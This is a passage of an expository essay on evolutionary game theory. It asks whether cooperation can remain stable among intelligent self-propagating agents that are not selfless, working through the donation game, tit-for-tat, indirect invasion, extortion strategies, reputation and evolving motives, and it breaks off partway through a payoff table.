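# Whether cooperation is evolutionarily stable among intelligent self-propagating agents that are not selfless

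## The question and the terms it needs

Cooperation, in evolutionary biology and game theory, means accepting a loss so that someone else benefits. It is common among living things, yet natural selection seems to work against it. Vervet monkeys, for example, give alarm calls when they see a predator, which warns the troop but also draws the predator's attention to the caller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* uses this case to explain the problem. A monkey that keeps quiet still hears the others' warnings and runs less risk, so it should leave more offspring, as should its quiet offspring. A troop full of callers may well outlive a troop full of silent monkeys, but silent monkeys can still multiply within the troop of callers. Richard Dawkins named this problem "subversion from within" in 1976.

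This can happen among monkeys that understand none of it, but the puzzle is harder when the agents do understand. A self-propagating agent makes or causes copies of itself, with inherited variation that affects how many copies follow. Its material payoff is whatever it gains that affects how much it reproduces, regardless of what it wants. Suppose such agents are intelligent enough to see that they gain by withholding cooperation, and that none of them cares about the others. Can cooperation among them last? The answer depends heavily on what "last" and "care" mean, and on which game the agents are playing.

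### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward). If both defect, each gets P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The ordering T > R > P > S makes the game a dilemma. Theorists usually also require R to exceed the average of T and S, so that two players who meet repeatedly can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

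The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism gives an example with payoffs in units of reproductive fitness (roughly, expected offspring). Against a cooperator, defecting earns 20 and cooperating earns 11. Against a defector, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 0. So defecting is better whatever the partner does, but two players who both defect get 5 each, when they could have had 11 each by cooperating.

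The donation game is the simplest special case. An actor who cooperates loses c and the partner gains b, with b larger than c. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates it with two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks and can choose whether to donate.

| Own choice, partner's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Donation game | Donation game with b = 3, c = 1 |
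|---|---|---|---|
| Defect, cooperate | T = 20 | b | 3 |
| Cooperate, cooperate | R = 11 | b − c | 2 |
| Defect, defect | P = 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | S = 0 | −c | −1 |

The negative number only means that the donor ends up below its starting point. Adding the same amount to every payoff would not change how the payoffs compare. The donation game is convenient because cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's payoff by exactly c, whoever the partner is. In the prisoner's dilemma with the numbers above, it lowers the payoff by 9 against a cooperator and by 5 against a defector.

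The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Suppose each of four members has 10 units and can put them into a common pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each ends with 20. If one holds back, the pot grows from 30 to 60, so the three contributors end with 15 each and the free rider ends with 25. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 10. Members do better individually by withholding because each unit they contribute returns only half a unit to them. In general, members have this incentive to withhold whenever the multiplier is smaller than the number of members, and contributing benefits the group whenever the multiplier is larger than one.

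In all three games, each individual prefers everyone cooperating to everyone defecting, but gains by defecting no matter how many others cooperate. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* takes this test from the psychologist Robyn Dawes.

### What it takes to resist invasion

Game theory's standard notion of a stable outcome is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by switching alone. This is too weak for evolution, because a player may still be able to switch without losing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives an example in which two players get 2 each if both choose the first option and 1 each otherwise. A population in which everyone plays the second option is in Nash equilibrium, since a lone deviant still gets 1, the same as everyone else. But as soon as two deviants meet, they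 get 2 each and start to take over.

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a stricter notion to a wide audience in 1973, the evolutionarily stable strategy or ESS. Write π(A, B) for the payoff to an agent that plays A against a partner that plays B. A strategy A is an ESS if, for every other strategy B, one of these holds:

- π(A, A) > π(B, A), so that A does better than B against the resident strategy A; or
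- π(A, A) = π(B, A) and π(A, B) > π(B, B), so that the two tie against A, and A does better against B than B does against itself.

A rare mutant almost always meets residents, so whether it spreads depends first on how its payoff against them compares with the payoff residents get against each other. Its occasional meetings with other mutants matter only if those two payoffs are equal.

The Hawk-Dove game, which Maynard Smith and Price used to analyse animal fights, shows why the second condition is needed. Two animals contest a resource worth 2. A Hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which subtracts 4 from its payoff, and a Dove backs off. Two Hawks therefore average −1 each, a Hawk takes the full 2 from a Dove, and two Doves get 1 each. If everyone plays Hawk half the time, every strategy averages 0.5, so the mixture is a Nash equilibrium, but nobody loses by deviating. The mixture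 still resists invasion because it does better against each pure strategy than that strategy does against itself. It averages −0.5 against Hawks, who average −1 against each other, and 1.5 against Doves, who get 1 from each other.

Neutral stability is a weaker condition than ESS but a stronger one than Nash equilibrium. A neutrally stable strategy does at least as well as any rare mutant, so the last inequality in the ESS definition becomes "greater than or equal to". The difference matters because a harmless variant can drift into a neutrally stable population by chance and, once it is common enough, let in a third strategy that could not have got in by itself. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion. Cooperative strategies are especially vulnerable to it, because variants that differ only in how they treat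 defectors behave alike when there are no defectors.

An ESS is also a weaker guarantee of stability than its name suggests. Josef Hofbauer and colleagues proved in 1979 that being an ESS is equivalent to having an "invasion barrier", a threshold share of mutants below which the residents always do better. The definition guarantees nothing about larger shares. It also considers only one type of mutant at a time and, as *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* explains, it assumes an infinite population from which players are drawn at random for each game. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no ESS.

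### How unconditional cooperation loses

The ESS definition is static. To follow a population over time, theorists mostly use the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published in 1978:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's average payoff, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when its payoff is below it, at a rate proportional to both the gap and the strategy's current share. An ESS is always a resting point to which the population returns after a small disturbance.

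Apply this to the one-shot donation game, with partners meeting at random and only two strategies, always cooperate and always defect. Let x be the share of cooperators. Everyone receives b with probability x, and only cooperators pay c, so

- cooperators earn bx − c,
- defectors earn bx,
- the population average is (b − c)x.

Putting these into the equation gives dx/dt = −c x(1 − x). This is negative whenever both types are present, so the share of cooperators always declines in a mixed population. If c = 1 and payoffs translate directly into growth rates, defectors go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 9.2 units of time. If b = 3, the average payoff falls from 1.98 to 0.02 over that time.

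The benefit b has dropped out of the equation because cooperators and defectors receive it equally, so a larger benefit can't slow the decline. A small population doesn't help either. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* derives a payoff gap of c + b/(N − 1) for a population of N. This is slightly worse for cooperators than c, because a cooperator can't receive its own donation and so has one fewer cooperator among its possible partners than a defector does.

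The ESS conditions lead to the same result more quickly. Against a cooperator, a defector earns b and another cooperator earns b − c, so unconditional cooperation isn't even a Nash equilibrium. Against a defector, another defector earns 0 and a cooperator earns −c, so defection is an ESS.

Intelligence, if anything, speeds this up. The replicator equation can't introduce a strategy that nobody plays, so under it a population of only cooperators would stay that way until a mutant appeared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evolutionary games contrasts this with the Brown-Nash-von Neumann dynamic, a learning rule under which agents know every available strategy and its payoff and switch to whatever beats the average, including options nobody has tried yet. Such agents can think of defecting by themselves, without waiting for a mutation.

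This result relies on three assumptions: the agents meet once, they meet at random, and cooperators help whoever they meet. Every serious argument for stable cooperation drops at least one of these. Reciprocity, for example, drops the first and the last. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, altruists can spread only if they meet each other more often than they would at random. If each type meets only its own kind, altruists get a payoff of 11 and selfish agents get 5.

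### Three things "selfless" can mean

Nothing in the calculation above refers to motives. A cooperator that acts from kindness and one that acts from blind habit disappear at the same rate. Whether cooperation needs selflessness is therefore a separate question, and the word has at least three meanings that are easy to run together:

- An act can be costly now. Paying c in the donation game is always selfless in this sense.
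- An act can be costly over a lifetime, lowering the actor's total reproduction while raising another's. This is biological altruism. Most honeybee workers never reproduce and spend their lives raising and defending the queen's offspring, whatever, if anything, they feel about it.
- A motive can be selfless, giving weight to another agent's payoff for its own sake and not for a return.

Clavien and Chapuisat (2012), in *Altruism across disciplines*, divide altruism slightly differently, into four concepts, and document how often researchers switch between them. Their first example is a 2003 paper by the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher. It explicitly defines altruism by costly acts rather than by psychology, but on the same page it explains people's behaviour by their "altruistic motives".

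An act that harms an animal now need not reduce the number of offspring it leaves over its lifetime. In some spiders and mantises, the female eats the male during or just after mating. Clavien and Chapuisat point out that where food is scarce and a male has little chance of mating again, he may leave more offspring if he doesn't try to escape, because his body feeds their mother. In that case, letting himself be eaten isn't biological altruism, even though it kills him.

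An act with a selfless motive also need not have a lifetime cost. Suppose someone loses a day's work, a cost of 1, to save a neighbour's tools from a fire, purely out of concern for the neighbour. Other people hear about it, decide that the rescuer is a good person to do business with, and over the next year bring in trade worth 3. The rescuer ends up 2 units better off than if the tools had burned. If material payoff governs reproduction, selection favours the disposition to help out of such concern.

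Whether cooperation can last without selflessness depends on which of three things selflessness means. If it means bearing any immediate cost, the answer is no by definition, at least in the donation game, because cooperating there means bearing a cost. If it means biological altruism, the question is whether cooperation can leave the cooperator better off over a lifetime. If it means a motive, the question is whether selfish agents, meaning agents that act only to raise their own material payoff, would keep cooperating. This version matters most for agents that can reason about their own interests, but it is also the hardest to test on people. Clavien and Chapuisat think the dispute over whether humans ever have purely other-directed motives may never be resolved, because it is so difficult to rule out a self-directed motive that the person is unaware of. Conversely, when people cooperate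 in situations where they benefit from it, an experimenter can't easily show that concern for others played no part.

### What counts as self-propagating

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ, their rates of survival and reproduction vary with those differences, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations. Lewontin argued that a population will evolve as long as all three hold.

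None of the three conditions requires genes. Lewontin stated that the correlation between parent and offspring could come from culture as well as from Mendelian inheritance, and that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, from molecules to whole ecosystems. Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that the replicator equation also describes agents that never reproduce, if each compares its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random and, when the other did better, copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. A business practice that spreads because competitors imitate profitable firms can therefore follow the same equation as a gene.

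Philosophers have since found that the principles need some correction. Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that fitness itself doesn't have to be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. Copying can also be inexact, as long as offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parental generation. Variation doesn't have to be random either, so changes that intelligent agents deliberately make to their successors still count.

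One of Godfrey-Smith's counterexamples shows that material payoff has to be measured as a rate when agents can copy themselves at different speeds. Two types of cell each split into exactly two, but one type splits every day and the other every second day. Both have the same number of offspring per individual, yet after ten days one cell of the fast type has 1,024 descendants and one of the slow type has 32. A cooperator that spends time helping others can therefore have fewer descendants than a defector at a given time, even if both make the same number of direct copies.

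The conditions do not guarantee change either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes populations that meet them but do not change, because selection keeps several variants in balance. But the donation-game argument applies wherever variation, inheritance and differential reproduction occur together, whether the agents are monkeys, firms or programs. Whether AI systems in use meet the conditions is an empirical question. A fleet of identical copies, for example, would lack variation, so selection among its members would have no differences to act on.

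## Theory of repeated dealings between selfish agents

Agents who expect to meet again can punish a partner's defection by withholding cooperation next time, which agents who meet only once cannot do. John Nash pointed this out in the 1950s, after Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had colleagues at the RAND Corporation play a prisoner's dilemma for several rounds and found that they seemed to become more cooperative. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak recount in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* that Nash argued the players had faced a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is a different game from a single-round one. Theorists call it direct reciprocity when an agent's cooperation with a partner depends on their previous interactions.

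### When tit-for-tat resists defection

Tit-for-tat, the best-known reciprocal strategy, cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's previous move. Suppose that after every round there is another one with probability w, the continuation probability, so that a relationship lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. In the donation game, two tit-for-tat players each earn b − c per round, or (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. A constant defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns b in the first round and nothing after that. So a lone defector does worse than the residents if

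(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

If w equals c/b exactly, tit-for-tat is still a Nash equilibrium, but defectors can now invade. They do as well against tit-for-tat as it does against itself, and better against other defectors than tit-for-tat does.

With b = 3 and c = 1, w only has to exceed 1/3. The table shows total payoffs when w = 0.9, which means ten rounds on average.

| Payoff to, against | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Always defect |
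|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| Always cooperate | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Always defect | 3 | 30 | 0 |

A lone defector among tit-for-tat players earns 3 while everyone else earns 20. An exploiter who defects only every other round, so that the partner keeps returning to cooperation, earns about 11. In the donation game, alternating like this beats cooperating only if constant defection does too. Alternators can be harder to keep out in other prisoner's dilemmas. With payoffs of 20, 11, 5 and 0, tit-for-tat keeps out constant defectors if w is above 0.6, but it keeps out alternators only if w is above 9/11, or about 0.82.

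In repeated dealings, an agent that wants only to raise its own payoff does best by cooperating if it expects its partner to play tit-for-tat, so cooperation does not require agents to care about each other.

Cooperation does require that the players not know which round is the last. If both know, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, because the other can't retaliate afterward. Then nothing they do in the second-to-last round can affect the last one, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Intelligence is a handicap in this case. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that players with too little memory to count to the last round can't follow this reasoning, so other equilibria may exist for them.

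By the folk theorem, when the end is uncertain and w is high enough, any feasible pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least the payoff for mutual defection. The possible outcomes include full cooperation, full defection, taking turns, and lopsided arrangements in which one player does most of the giving. Selfish agents can therefore sustain cooperation, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that they will.

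### Getting started among defectors

Constant defection is stable against a lone reciprocator at any w. Among defectors, a single tit-for-tat player gives once to each partner and gets nothing back, so it earns −1 per relationship while the defectors earn 0.

A small cluster of reciprocators does better. Suppose they are so rare that defectors hardly ever meet them, but a fraction p of the reciprocators' meetings are with each other. They earn an average of 20p − (1 − p), or 21p − 1, and can spread if this is above zero, which requires p to be above 1/21. If everyone meets at random, reciprocators have to make up more than 1/18 of the population. This threshold is a little higher because defectors then meet reciprocators too, and earn 3 each time.

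In a small population, tit-for-tat can spread through luck, without clustering. Hilbe and colleagues show that, with the same payoffs and w, a single tit-for-tat mutant among nine defectors takes over more often than the one time in ten expected from chance alone.

Political scientist Robert Axelrod made these ideas famous with two computer tournaments. In the first, game theorists submitted programs to play a 200-round prisoner's dilemma against each other, and tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, had the highest average score. Axelrod writes on the *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that tit-for-tat won again in a larger tournament with 62 entries. These wins are weaker evidence for tit-for-tat than they seem, because the winner depends on which other programs enter. According to Hilbe and colleagues, a more lenient program that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won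 the first tournament if anyone had submitted it.

Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton then combined the tournament results with an ESS analysis in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981). They concluded that reciprocal cooperation can get started among defectors, do well against many other strategies, and "resist invasion once fully established".

### How leniency lets defectors in

The last part of that conclusion is right about defectors who arrive alone, but defectors can also invade indirectly. In the table, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both earn 20 against themselves and each other, so unconditional cooperators can spread by chance, which can then allow defectors to invade.

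Let y be the share of unconditional cooperators in a population where everyone else plays tit-for-tat. A constant defector earns 30 from each unconditional cooperator and 3 from each tit-for-tat player, or 3 + 27y on average. Defectors can invade once y exceeds 17/27, about 63%, because they then earn more than the residents' 20. If tit-for-tat players still make up more than 1/18 of the remaining population after the unconditional cooperators have gone, tit-for-tat recovers. Otherwise defection takes over.

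Every strategy that doesn't randomise has the same problem as tit-for-tat. When two agents play such a strategy against each other, they always make the same sequence of moves. A variant can make the same moves along that sequence but react differently to some departure from it. The two strategies earn the same in every pairing, so neither ESS condition holds. Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein pointed out in 1984 that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no ESS. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, directed the objection at Axelrod's conclusions. Their argument is stronger than the point about ties because it involves combinations of mutants that do better than the residents.

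Drift can also open a population of constant defectors to invasion. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects first and then copies its partner, so among constant defectors it always defects, earns the same as they do, and can drift in. With the payoffs above, a mutant that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner loses 1.9 against a constant defector but earns 17 against suspicious tit-for-tat, so it can invade once suspicious tit-for-tat exceeds about 10% of the population. In this example, it takes much less drift to open a defecting population to cooperators than to open a tit-for-tat population to defectors.

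*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that if w is large enough, every equilibrium of the repeated game is open to indirect invasion. The proof covers every possible rule for choosing a next move from the history of moves, including rules with unlimited memory, so it applies to more intelligent agents too. Even a sophisticated resident that wants to punish leniency before it becomes common can't detect it until somebody defects. The theorem assumes that agents see only moves, so it doesn't cover agents that can inspect each other's strategies directly.

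Cooperation should therefore rise and collapse in cycles, and in simulations it does. The 2018 paper by the same two authors represented strategies as programs of unlimited size and let populations of 512 and 1,024 evolve with w = 0.75. Average payoffs repeatedly fell and rose as cooperation collapsed and recovered. Axelrod had seen similar collapses in 1987, in populations of only 20. Some early studies that reported the emergence of cooperation stopped too soon to see whether it would last.

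### Mistakes and the cost of vigilance

So far we have assumed that agents never make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating until another mistake happens to end the cycle. In a long enough relationship, each cooperates only half the time, however rare the mistakes are.

One remedy is to forgive some defections. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation, and cooperates with probability q after a defection. A higher q lets it recover from errors sooner, but also lets a constant defector gain more from it. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) gives the upper limit on q as 1 − c/(bw). With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the limit is again 17/27, because a defector gains the same on average whether 17 out of 27 agents always forgive or every agent forgives with probability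 17/27.

Another remedy is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move if that move earned at least the payoff for mutual cooperation and otherwise switches. After an error, two such players defect together for one round and then resume cooperating. But the strategy cooperates with a constant defector every other round, so it resists defectors in this game only if w is above 1/2, compared with 1/3 for tit-for-tat.

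Win-stay, lose-shift also shows how mistakes can help. A player using it who accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator gets the highest payoff and so keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators are then no longer neutral, because the residents exploit them. More generally, mistakes make every possible history occur occasionally, so differences between strategies that would otherwise stay hidden affect payoffs. Hilbe and colleagues therefore note that indirect invasions, which are otherwise always possible, may not be when players make mistakes. It is less clear how much protection this gives in practice, because selection against lenient variants is weak when mistakes are rare, and drift can still overpower it in a finite population.

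Complexity costs, the fitness a strategy loses by being more complicated, work against cooperation. Being ready to retaliate may take memory, attention or a larger brain, even in a population where nobody ever defects. If this lowers fitness at all, unconditional cooperators do slightly better than tit-for-tat players in such a population, so selection favours them, where otherwise they could spread only by drift. Suspicious tit-for-tat is at a similar disadvantage in a population of defectors, which removes one way for cooperation to return. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2019) proves that with small complexity costs, constant defection has an invasion barrier that holds against every mutant, while every more cooperative equilibrium is vulnerable to indirect invasion. The paper also finds that the average level of cooperation can still lie anywhere between zero and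 its level without complexity costs, depending on how small the costs are and how large the population is.

### Extortion and generosity

Selfish agents might also use reciprocity to get more than an equal share. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered zero-determinant strategies, which let one player fix a linear relation between the two players' payoffs no matter what the other does, and some of these strategies are extortionate.

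Suppose two agents play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 over a very long relationship, and one of them, the extortioner, cooperates with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperated and never after its partner defected. If the partner cooperates in a fraction g of all rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 5g/7 of them. Per round, the extortioner then earns 3g − 5g/7 = 16g/7, and the partner earns 15g/7 − g = 8g/7, exactly half as much. The partner still does best by cooperating every time, and any increase in its own payoff raises the extortioner's by twice as much.

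A generous strategy reverses this relation. Suppose an agent always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability 2/7 after its partner defects. If the partner doesn't always cooperate, both get less than the 2 per round they would get from mutual cooperation, but the generous agent's shortfall is twice its partner's. The long-run payoffs per round are as follows.

| Payoff to, against | Extortionate | Generous | Always defect |
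|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Generous | 0.67 | 2 | −0.29 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |

The extortioner never earns less than its partner, but it can't take over a generous population, because it earns 1.33 there while the residents earn 2 from each other. It also doesn't last once it is common. When two extortioners meet, each responds by cooperating less often than the other did, until both stop. A generous mutant can then invade, because it earns 0.67 against them, which is more than they earn from each other. Extortion can still help cooperation get started. In a population of constant defectors, an extortioner does as well as the residents, so it can drift in, and unlike them it responds to cooperation.

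Hilbe and colleagues sort the successful strategies into partners, which aim for the payoff of mutual cooperation but retaliate when exploited, and rivals, which make sure they never earn less than their opponent. In their simulations, selection favours partners when populations are large, relationships are long and mistakes are rare. It favours rivals in small populations, where an agent can get ahead by lowering the payoffs of its few competitors. In games with more than two players, the share of strategies that can sustain cooperation shrinks as the group grows.

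Generosity has its own weak point. In a population where everybody cooperates, nothing prevents forgiveness from drifting above the limit at which defection pays.

### When the payoffs evolve too

All these models fix the benefit b and the cost c in advance, although agents can often change how much is at stake. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) lets mutations alter the payoffs as well as the strategies. In its main simulations, populations of 100 started with b = 3 and c = 1, and a larger benefit came with a larger cost, according to b = 1.25c + 1.75.

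Cooperators dominated at first, and among them a mutant with higher stakes does better. If the cost of cooperating, c, rises from 1 to 5 and the benefit, b, rises from 3 to 8, for example, the gain from mutual cooperation rises from 2 to 3, but the ratio of benefit to cost falls from 3 to 1.6. Resistance to defectors depends on that ratio. In a very long relationship, generous tit-for-tat can forgive up to two thirds of defections at a ratio of 3, but only three eighths at 1.6. As the stakes rose, fewer cooperative strategies could resist invasion, more defecting ones could, and the populations shifted to defection. Average payoffs often fell, even though mutual cooperation would have yielded more than ever. "In a sense the cooperators are paving the way for their own demise," Stewart said in the university's account of the work, *Game theory analysis shows how evolution favors cooperation's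 collapse* (2014).

This collapse depends on the assumed trade-off between benefits and costs. Stewart and Plotkin found that cooperation survives if mutations can raise the benefit without raising the cost. In some versions where costs increase faster than benefits, cooperation becomes more common while yielding a lower payoff. When they let exploited cooperators recover part of their losses, populations evolved out of the prisoner's dilemma after cooperation collapsed and into the Snowdrift game, in which the best reply is the opposite of one's partner's move. Most of these populations ended up alternating between cooperation and defection.

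The logic of the collapse doesn't seem to depend on blind mutation. Selfish agents who choose their own joint ventures have the same reason to pick larger ones when their partners are reliable.

### Large populations and frequent mutation

The most optimistic result on direct reciprocity comes from *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026), which simulated 289 games on a grid of payoffs, including prisoner's dilemmas, Snowdrift games, Stag Hunts (where the best reply is to do the same as one's partner) and Harmony games (where cooperating is always best). A strategy consisted of 16 probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last two rounds. In each generation, agents played a repeated game with randomly chosen partners. Each agent then had a 0.01 probability of adopting a new random strategy. Otherwise, it compared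 its earnings with another agent's and tended to copy that agent's strategy if the other had earned more.

With 1,000 agents, the average payoff over ten runs reached the maximum possible in all 289 games. In games where alternating gives a higher payoff than constant cooperation, the populations learned to alternate. With 100 agents, payoffs stayed low in many of the games.

Population size matters even more when cooperation is barely worthwhile. In a donation game where the cost was about 95% of the benefit, the median cooperation rate was 54% with 100 agents, 97% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000. When the cost was 99% of the benefit and agents had one-round memory, cooperation failed completely in populations below about 2,500.

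Cooperation still broke down in these simulations, usually after reciprocators drifted towards leniency, as the theory predicts. But in large populations, a steady supply of mutants kept strategies diverse, which slowed the drift. Frequent mutation also shortened the periods of defection, because the reciprocators that ended them appeared sooner.

These results depend on several assumptions. Nowak drew new strategies from the whole range of possibilities and favoured extreme ones, which almost always or almost never cooperate after a given history. With uniformly random mutation, many games stayed unresolved. Earlier studies in which mutants resembled their parents also found less cooperation. Relationships were infinitely long in most runs and averaged about 1,000 rounds in the finite version. Very strong selection also hindered cooperation. When agents copied almost anyone who had earned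 slightly more, populations of 100 got stuck in defection and cooperated at most about 15% of the time, so being better at spotting and copying success doesn't necessarily make a population more cooperative.

More mutation doesn't always help cooperation either. *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies* (2010) found that strategies evolve towards cooperation when opponents are predictable enough, and towards defection when they aren't. This fits Nowak's finding that mutation rates above about 5% overwhelmed selection. Below that rate, the two sets of results seem to disagree. Population size may be part of the reason, since in Nowak's smallest populations mutation only ever shortened the periods of cooperation.

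### Uninvadable, or cooperative most of the time

The impossibility theorem and Nowak's simulations are compatible because they use different standards of stability. If "stable" means uninvadable, repetition alone doesn't make cooperation stable. But defection isn't stable either when agents make no mistakes and complex strategies carry no fitness penalty, so a population that cooperates 99% of the time and one that defects 99% of the time both count as unstable. The share of time a population spends cooperating seems the better measure for predicting what one would observe.

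It is also a weaker guarantee, because the share depends on the population's size and on how new strategies arise, and an average doesn't measure the harm a collapse does. In Nowak's donation games with a 95% cost and one-round memory, populations of 1,000 cooperated for up to about 50,000 generations at a stretch. Periods of defection lasted only a few hundred generations at the most favourable mutation rates. If a few hundred generations of defection would wipe out the population, it would die out before cooperation could return.

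Everything so far also requires agents to recognise a partner they have met before. Alexander Feigel and Alexandre Morozov argue that recognition alone may be nearly sufficient. In their models, cooperation evolves when agents vary their willingness to cooperate from one opponent to another, without any explicit rule for reciprocating. According to their abstract, the mechanism still needs consistent recognition over multiple encounters, although Neuroscience News' *Rethinking the Prisoner's Dilemma* presents it as cooperation without reputation or repeated favours.

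### Reputation among strangers

Agents who rarely meet the same partner twice can still cooperate if they learn how their partners treated others, a mechanism called indirect reciprocity. A defector then risks losing the cooperation of everyone who learns of the defection, so a selfish agent has a reason to help a stranger it may never see again.

Pal and colleagues derive the condition for a population of n agents who meet in random pairs while everyone else watches. Each observer mistakes cooperation for defection, or the reverse, with probability ε. If w is now the probability that the same two agents will meet again, full cooperation can be an equilibrium when

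w > c / [b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)].

With only two agents there are no observers, and the threshold reduces to c/b as before. With 50 agents, b = 3 and c = 1, w has to exceed only 1/99 if observers make no mistakes. If they are wrong 30% of the time, the threshold is about 0.08, still far below the 1/3 that direct reciprocity needs. At an error rate of one third, the threshold is 1/3 again, and above roughly 34%, no w is high enough. In a large population, cooperation depends on whether (1 − 2ε)b is greater than c, so accurate information about strangers matters in the way that the chance of meeting again matters between acquaintances.

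A cooperative equilibrium may exist without a population ever reaching it. When Pal and colleagues simulated evolution with rare mutations, indirect reciprocity was the only kind of reciprocity that produced cooperation in short relationships (w = 0.5). In long ones (w = 0.99), direct reciprocity produced more cooperation than indirect reciprocity. Generalised reciprocity, in which agents treat the next person as the last person treated them, can sustain cooperation in equilibrium whenever direct reciprocity can, but the simulated populations ended up defecting.

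Some evidence suggests that reputation systems can withstand mutants. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019) studies a rule called GrimK, under which agents permanently lose others' cooperation once their record shows K defections. When lifespans are long and errors rare, suitable versions of GrimK remain strictly the best choice even after a small share of agents switches to a different K. They can support a share of cooperators up to l/(1 + l), where l is what a cooperator loses against a defector, on a scale where mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 and mutual defection 0. If l is 4, the maximum is 80%. The result requires that defecting gains less against a cooperator than against a defector, which rules out the donation game, where the gain is the same against both. The paper also considers only mutants that follow GrimK with a different K, a much weaker test than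 the repeated-game theorems require.

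## Theory of evolving motives

Tit-for-tat and competing strategies are rules of behavior, and selection acts on them directly. Intelligent agents instead mostly choose how to act, based on the outcomes they want and what they expect a partner to do. If they pass on motives rather than rules, selection can affect those motives only through the choices they lead to.

Economists study how motives evolve using the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. Each agent inherits a utility function, which ranks outcomes and needn't have anything to do with reproduction. When two agents meet, each does what is best by its own utility function, given what the other does. Their choices earn them material payoffs. Utility functions whose owners earn more become more common, while the agents' rationality stays fixed.

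Selfish agents aim at exactly what selection rewards, but they may not easily outcompete others, because an agent's payoff also depends on its partner. A partner who knows what an agent wants may treat it differently. This is why, as Thomas Schelling argued in 1960, an agent can benefit from being committed to acting against its own interest. For example, a trader who would feel too guilty to cheat may get offers that nobody would make to a known cheat.

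### How much weight to give a partner

*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) models agents that each inherit a weight d between 0 and 1. An agent values an outcome at (1 − d) times its own material payoff plus d times its partner's. A selfish agent has d = 0, and an agent with d = 0.5 values both payoffs equally. Agents meet once, know each other's d, and reproduce according to their material payoffs alone.

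If the partner in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates, cooperating gives both agents R, while defecting gives the agent T and the partner S. The agent prefers to cooperate if

R > (1 − d)T + dS, which simplifies to d > (T − R)/(T − S).

If the partner defects, defecting gives both agents P, while cooperating gives the agent S and the partner T. The agent prefers to cooperate if

(1 − d)S + dT > P, which simplifies to d > (P − S)/(T − S).

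These two thresholds divide agents into four types:

- **Unconditional defectors** have a d below both thresholds. Selfish agents are the extreme case.
- **Unconditional cooperators** have a d above both.
- **Conditional cooperators** have a d above (T − R)/(T − S) but below (P − S)/(T − S). They cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.
- **Conditional defectors** have a d above (P − S)/(T − S) but below (T − R)/(T − S). They exploit cooperators and give in to defectors.

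If T = 5, R = 4.5, P = 1 and S = 0, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2, so an agent with d = 0.15 is a conditional cooperator. It cooperates with a cooperator because it values mutual cooperation at 4.5 and exploiting the cooperator at 4.25. It defects against a defector because it values mutual defection at 1 and being exploited at 0.75.

When two agents with d = 0.15 meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, because each wants to do what the other does. Salahshour and Couzin assume that agents randomise in such cases, so here each cooperates half the time. The material payoffs are as follows.

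| Payoff to, against | Selfish (d = 0) | Conditional cooperator (d = 0.15) | Unconditional cooperator (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 1 | 5 |
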